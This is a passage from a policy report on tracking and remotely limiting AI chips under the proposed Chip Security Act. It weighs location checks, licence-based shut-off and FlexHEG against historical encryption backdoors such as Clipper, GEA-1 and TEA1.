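*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar conclusion with more reservations. It compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and recommends a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Pings become cheaper than sending inspectors as more chips go into use. CSET calls the system's cost "feasible but non-trivial" and thinks it would produce useful leads, but finds significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It also ranks pings above mail-in inspections, while Avellar and Grunewald rate the two equally.

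The CSET report advises regulators to let companies try out their own methods at first. BIS could later choose among them or leave the choice open. The report also recommends putting a single body in charge of knowing where each chip should be, even after resale, and having an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. Otherwise a chip company could end up judging whether its own customers had broken the rules.

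### The industry's objections and Nvidia's software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

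Nvidia's recent conduct supports him, though, because the company can hardly argue that tracking is infeasible while requiring customers to install tracking software. On 30 November, Faisal reports, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips so that US officials can audit them. Three days later, Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed the software to help detect smuggling.

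The "untested" objection is better. Cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia have good reason to leave the software running, so its success with them doesn't show that it can resist smugglers, who have good reason to remove it or never connect the machine. It's also not obvious that a rule for neoclouds would help with the customers' customers' customer whom Huang blamed. CSET's proposal for a trial period before any fixed mandate sensibly answers this objection, and the committee's flexible text allows it.

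### Location checks and the five conditions

Export suites put users at risk by giving them a weak key in place of a strong one. A location check leaves the chip's calculations and encryption keys unchanged, so telling the US government which country a chip is in doesn't make a bank that uses it more vulnerable to theft.

But a signal-based check adds security risks. The computer needs code that handles messages from outside, and such code can have bugs. FREAK depended on browsers mishandling one message. Some operators would have to open a network connection to machines they had deliberately isolated. And a central record of where the world's advanced chips are, and who uses them, would be worth stealing. The committee's text allows but does not require Commerce to keep such a record. Rehman wants it to be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and perhaps with treaties later.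 But a more complete record would also do more damage if it leaked.

Who is harmed depends on which part fails. If a smuggler fakes a chip's location, the US government loses track of the chip, but the person using it loses no data. In FREAK, by contrast, the victim was the person using the browser. Users would be at risk if a bug in the location code gave an attacker control of the rest of the machine. Avellar and Grunewald's design limits this risk by giving the component that holds the key only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip. The July 2025 draft also directed Commerce to study whether further functions might introduce new vulnerabilities.

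The location-check code could easily spread to American data centres, since it is simpler for Nvidia to maintain one version of its firmware than two. But unlike the American servers that had to work with export browsers, chips in the United States don't need to respond to landmark servers, so Nvidia could leave the function out of domestic chips, or at least switch it off.

How hard the location check would be to withdraw depends on its form. Inspections can simply stop, but firmware stays on the chip until someone removes it, and a function fixed in the circuits lasts as long as the chip. If Congress repealed the Act and the landmark servers shut down, the firmware might keep listening for challenges that nobody sends. DROWN exploited similar forgotten code in SSLv2. A few chip designers could write an update to remove the check, which is a far smaller job than persuading the operators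 of millions of web servers to change their settings, but data centres would still have to install it. Congress could reduce the problem by setting an end date for the check and making the designers responsible for removing it.

Location checks should also hold up better over time than export keys did. Export keys became weaker as computers got better at factoring 512-bit numbers, whereas location checks rely on the speed of light, which faster computers can't change. None of the bill's texts limits the length of the key a chip signs with. Extracting keys from chips may well get cheaper, which would make the check less useful to the government but would not expose the traffic of everyone who uses the chips.

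Much therefore depends on what Commerce adds after the first location check. The committee's text still lets the department require "enhanced" mechanisms once it finishes its study, and the software channel that delivers a location check could also deliver more intrusive functions.

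## Remote limits and shut-off built into chips

A location check can show the US government that a chip has gone missing, but the chip still works for whoever has it. Some researchers therefore want chips that slow down or stop unless somebody keeps authorising them. Early versions of the Chip Security Act listed such functions for study, and the committee's text allows the Commerce Department to consider them.

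### How the controls would work

The simplest proposal is offline licensing. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, presents it as a way to stop people from using smuggled chips.

1. The chip starts with an allowance of operations and counts it down as it works.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the owner sends a random number from the chip to a licensing authority.
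3. The authority signs the number along with a new allowance. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored in its circuits and adds the allowance.
4. If the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops.

An H100 running nonstop at its full 16-bit speed would perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so a licence for that many operations would last at least that long. The chip needs no permanent connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that people could handle renewals, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a chip can check a licence entirely offline. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes a version from the research organisation RAND that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features in a similar way.

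A single licence check would be an obvious target for anyone with physical access to the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

With either design, the authority can disable a chip remotely by refusing to renew its licence. It doesn't have to send a shutdown command.

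Other proposals would cap the speed of a chip's connections outside an approved group of chips. A cap could block large training runs, which need many chips to exchange data quickly, and leave most ordinary use alone, because answering questions requires a chip to send out little more than text. One proposal that Ansari describes would set the limit below 1 gigabyte per second, compared with the 900 that an H100 can reach inside the group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a group of 128 chips. But developers are getting better at training over slow links. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

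*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious design, known as FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in and out. This processor could confirm that a training run stayed under a given number of operations without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

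Ansari rated the readiness of these ideas in April 2026:

| Control | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Off-switch built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Remote disabling by withholding a licence | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Connection limits outside the chip | Near-term |
| Connection limits built into the chip | Speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

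"Needs research and development" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in November 2024, when they thought engineers could probably design and test one form of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that controls on the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then take four more years to become widespread. By that estimate, a programme starting today would take until at least 2032.

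### China's suspicions and Nvidia's reply

In July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that says, citing the regulator, that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025), a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, linked these suspicions to the bill in Congress.

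No law required either function at the time, and Nvidia denied that its chips had them. American proposals were still enough to cast doubt on a chip already on sale. This is fair evidence that suspicion alone can damage trust, though it doesn't show how many sales Nvidia lost. Beijing also had an interest in promoting Chinese chips and might have objected to Nvidia's for another reason.

In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that a kill switch wired into a chip would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control, and an open invitation for disaster". It warned that hackers could find and use the switch, and that one failure could take down many systems at once. Nvidia compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It accepted software that monitors or disables a device if the user chooses it.

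Some of this is overstated. The post lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the machines that use Nvidia's chips, but CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the bill's supporters say it covers only specialised data-centre chips. An offline licence is not a secret backdoor, since the owner has to renew it. Nvidia also now requires foreign neoclouds to run its tracking software. This weakens the company's distinction between optional software and imposed controls, although tracking a chip is much less drastic than stopping it.

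The point about a single failure is much harder to answer. If every chip needs licences from one authority, a fire, a court order or a political dispute at that authority could stop them all. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That works well for a shutdown command, because no single government could send one. But if licences expire and five governments must all sign each renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by doing nothing. A majority rule would be safer, because three would have to withhold their signatures. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems, and nobody has built a prototype.

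Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the argument is irrelevant to the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors, but the clause it cites stops short of banning them.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. Clipper came out of the same export rules as the 40-bit browsers, but with Clipper the government offered to let companies export strong encryption freely if the government kept a way to read the encrypted data. This arrangement is called key escrow because a third party holds copies of the keys.

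*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how Clipper worked. The chip encrypted calls with an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. At the start of each call, it also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This block contained the chip's serial number, a checksum and the key for that call, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. Two agencies each held one share of the chip's key. Investigators with a wiretap order would read the serial number, get both shares and combine them to decrypt the call.

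The receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid access field, so that people could not simply leave the field out. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, tested a sample card the NSA had given him. The chip could check the field only by its 16-bit checksum, which had only 65,536 possible values. A user could keep trying made-up fields until the chip accepted one. The call would then have the full protection of the strong cipher, and the government could not use the field to decrypt it.

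The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip let users lock the government out. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which criticises chip controls, wrongly says that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Blaze's result is therefore a better warning to governments that want to rely on an off-switch than to chip buyers. A smuggler would have the hardware in hand, as Blaze did, and plenty of time to look for a way round the control.

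Clipper put users at risk because thieves would have wanted the agencies' database of keys. A licensing authority would not need such a database. A thief who stole its signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips but could not use it to decrypt the owners' data.

Only AT&T built a full product around Clipper's key escrow system. It was a telephone device that cost more than $1,000, and the government had promised to buy a significant quantity. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw, because buyers could increasingly get encryption cheaply in software. Hardly anyone adopted Clipper's access route, but the weakness in export-grade encryption spread to millions of servers. A chip mandate would spread just as widely, because buyers couldn't refuse the function as they refused Clipper. Clipper's failure is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if everyone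 had to have such a function.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that older chips could stay vulnerable after Congress or Commerce updates the rules. FREAK and Logjam would be better evidence than Clipper that a flaw can remain after the rule that caused it has changed. But neither the Center's article nor Nvidia's post mentions them, and explicit references to them seem to be very rare in the debate over chip controls. Even supporters cite Clipper. CNAS uses it as the example of a bad design and Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones, as the example of a good one.

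### Weak ciphers in phones and radios

GEA-1 and TEA1, two European ciphers that manufacturers built into devices, are closer to export-grade encryption than Clipper is. GEA-1 protected early mobile internet connections. TEA1 is one of the ciphers in TETRA, a radio standard for emergency services, industry and infrastructure.

| Cipher | Stated key length | Effective key length | Designed | How long it lasted |
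|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 1998 | Still in phones from 2016–2018 |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | Mid-1990s | Still in wide use in the 2020s |

The European standards body ETSI required the designers of the GEA-1 cipher to make it exportable under the restrictions of the time. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, found how the designers had apparently weakened it to comply. The cipher turns its key into the starting values of three registers. Two of these hold 64 bits in total but can start in only 2⁴⁰ combinations, instead of nearly 2⁶⁴. The team generated a million random variants of the design and none came close to being this weak, so the weakness is very unlikely to be an accident.

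ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found it in all six phones they tested, including models from Apple, Samsung and Huawei. A survey of 100 mobile operators found none using it, but an attacker with a fake base station could exploit a phone's support for GEA-1 to decrypt an earlier session that had used a stronger cipher. The practical danger is now modest because most traffic has further encryption, though an attacker could still learn which sites a phone contacts (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*, 2021). The phone industry's certification scheme added tests for GEA-1's absence only after the researchers reported the problem, about eight years after the ban.

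TEA1's weakness stayed secret for longer. ETSI gave the design only to approved parties under non-disclosure agreements, and it became public when Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) described it in *All cops are broadcasting*. The three, who work at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, extracted the cipher from an ordinary Motorola radio and found that it compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits. One consumer graphics card could try every possible 32-bit key in under a minute. Slides for Meijer's talk *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023) list TEA1 as "readily exportable".

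According to Crypto Museum, ETSI denied that the short key was a backdoor and said its length had been appropriate in the late 1990s. The researchers responded by breaking TEA1 on a 1998 laptop. ETSI's defence also doesn't explain why customers had to believe they were getting 80 bits. No update can fix TEA1 and keep it compatible with existing radios. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* reports that pipelines, railways and power grids still use it widely.

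Both cases show how long a flaw can last in equipment people have already bought, even after the official body in charge has banned it. Neither can be used to predict what an off-switch would do, because an off-switch would not weaken a cipher.

Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG's whole design to be open source so that outsiders can inspect it. This would avoid the secrecy that hid TEA1's weakness, which was obvious to anyone who saw the design. But openness doesn't guarantee that flaws will be found quickly. OpenSSL's code was public throughout the years when it contained the bug that made the fastest form of DROWN possible.

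### Repairing chips after sale

Hardware security has a mixed record. The Motorola radio kept its ciphers in a protected part of the processor, but the Midnight Blue team extracted them. Ansari calls the history of SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive code, "cautionary" because researchers kept finding ways to break into it. CNAS, which supports these mechanisms, says companies don't usually design the commercial versions to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip. Baker and colleagues see "severe security challenges" in relying on features inside AI chips, and warn that insecure chips may need replacing. That could be an enormous job, since Nvidia delivered about a million chips to China alone in 2024.

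Firmware updates could fix many flaws without replacing the chips. FlexHEG's guarantee processor might have to install new firmware every three months or block the chip from running, so owners would be unlikely to leave old code in place. Nvidia's phrase "a permanent flaw" therefore doesn't fit flaws in firmware, but it does fit the embedded off-switch, whose public keys are in memory that can't be rewritten. If a thief stole the matching signing key, the chips would go on accepting forged licences.

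It should also help that owners replace AI chips much sooner than radio networks, which may run for decades. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that the data-centre chips now in use, many of which lack these controls, will keep running for a substantial transition period, and flawed chips could last just as long.

### What an owner could lose

A licence requirement does not change the chip's encryption, but it makes the owner depend on someone else's permission. A failure would be more likely to interrupt service than to expose secrets. The interruption could still be serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns of a risk to life if chips stop working in safety or healthcare systems that have no backup.

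Some designs would be much easier for outsiders to exploit than others. If chips obeyed a remote shutdown command, anyone who could forge the command could stop them. Chips with offline licences have no such command, so an attacker would have to block renewals until the allowance ran out, or find a bug in the code that checks licences. Larger allowances give owners more time to notice a problem, but let smugglers use the chips for longer.

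FlexHEG carries a greater risk to secrecy because its guarantee processor handles all the data going in and out. An attacker who took over the processor might be able to read that data, and because updates are compulsory, anyone who could sign a false one would have a way in. Of these proposals, FlexHEG could come closest to the harm of export-grade encryption, where people's own equipment exposed their data without any sign of trouble.

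The controls would probably reach people the rule was not aimed at. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. American owners could get unlimited licences, but their chips would still contain the control circuits and any bugs in them.

Repeal would differ from the end of the encryption rules, when few operators noticed the leftover cipher suites. If a licensing authority closed, chips would begin to fail and their owners would complain at once. The authority could prevent this by issuing every chip a permanent licence before closing. Lawmakers could also set an expiry date for the scheme in advance, provided they required those permanent licences too.

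Attacks would get cheaper over the years, as they did for 512-bit keys. A forged licence would only give somebody more use of a chip, so the government would lose control without any harm to the owner. A forged firmware update, however, could take over the machine, so designers would need a way to replace the signature method before attackers could break it. If they hard-wired that method into the circuits, the only remedy would be a new chip.
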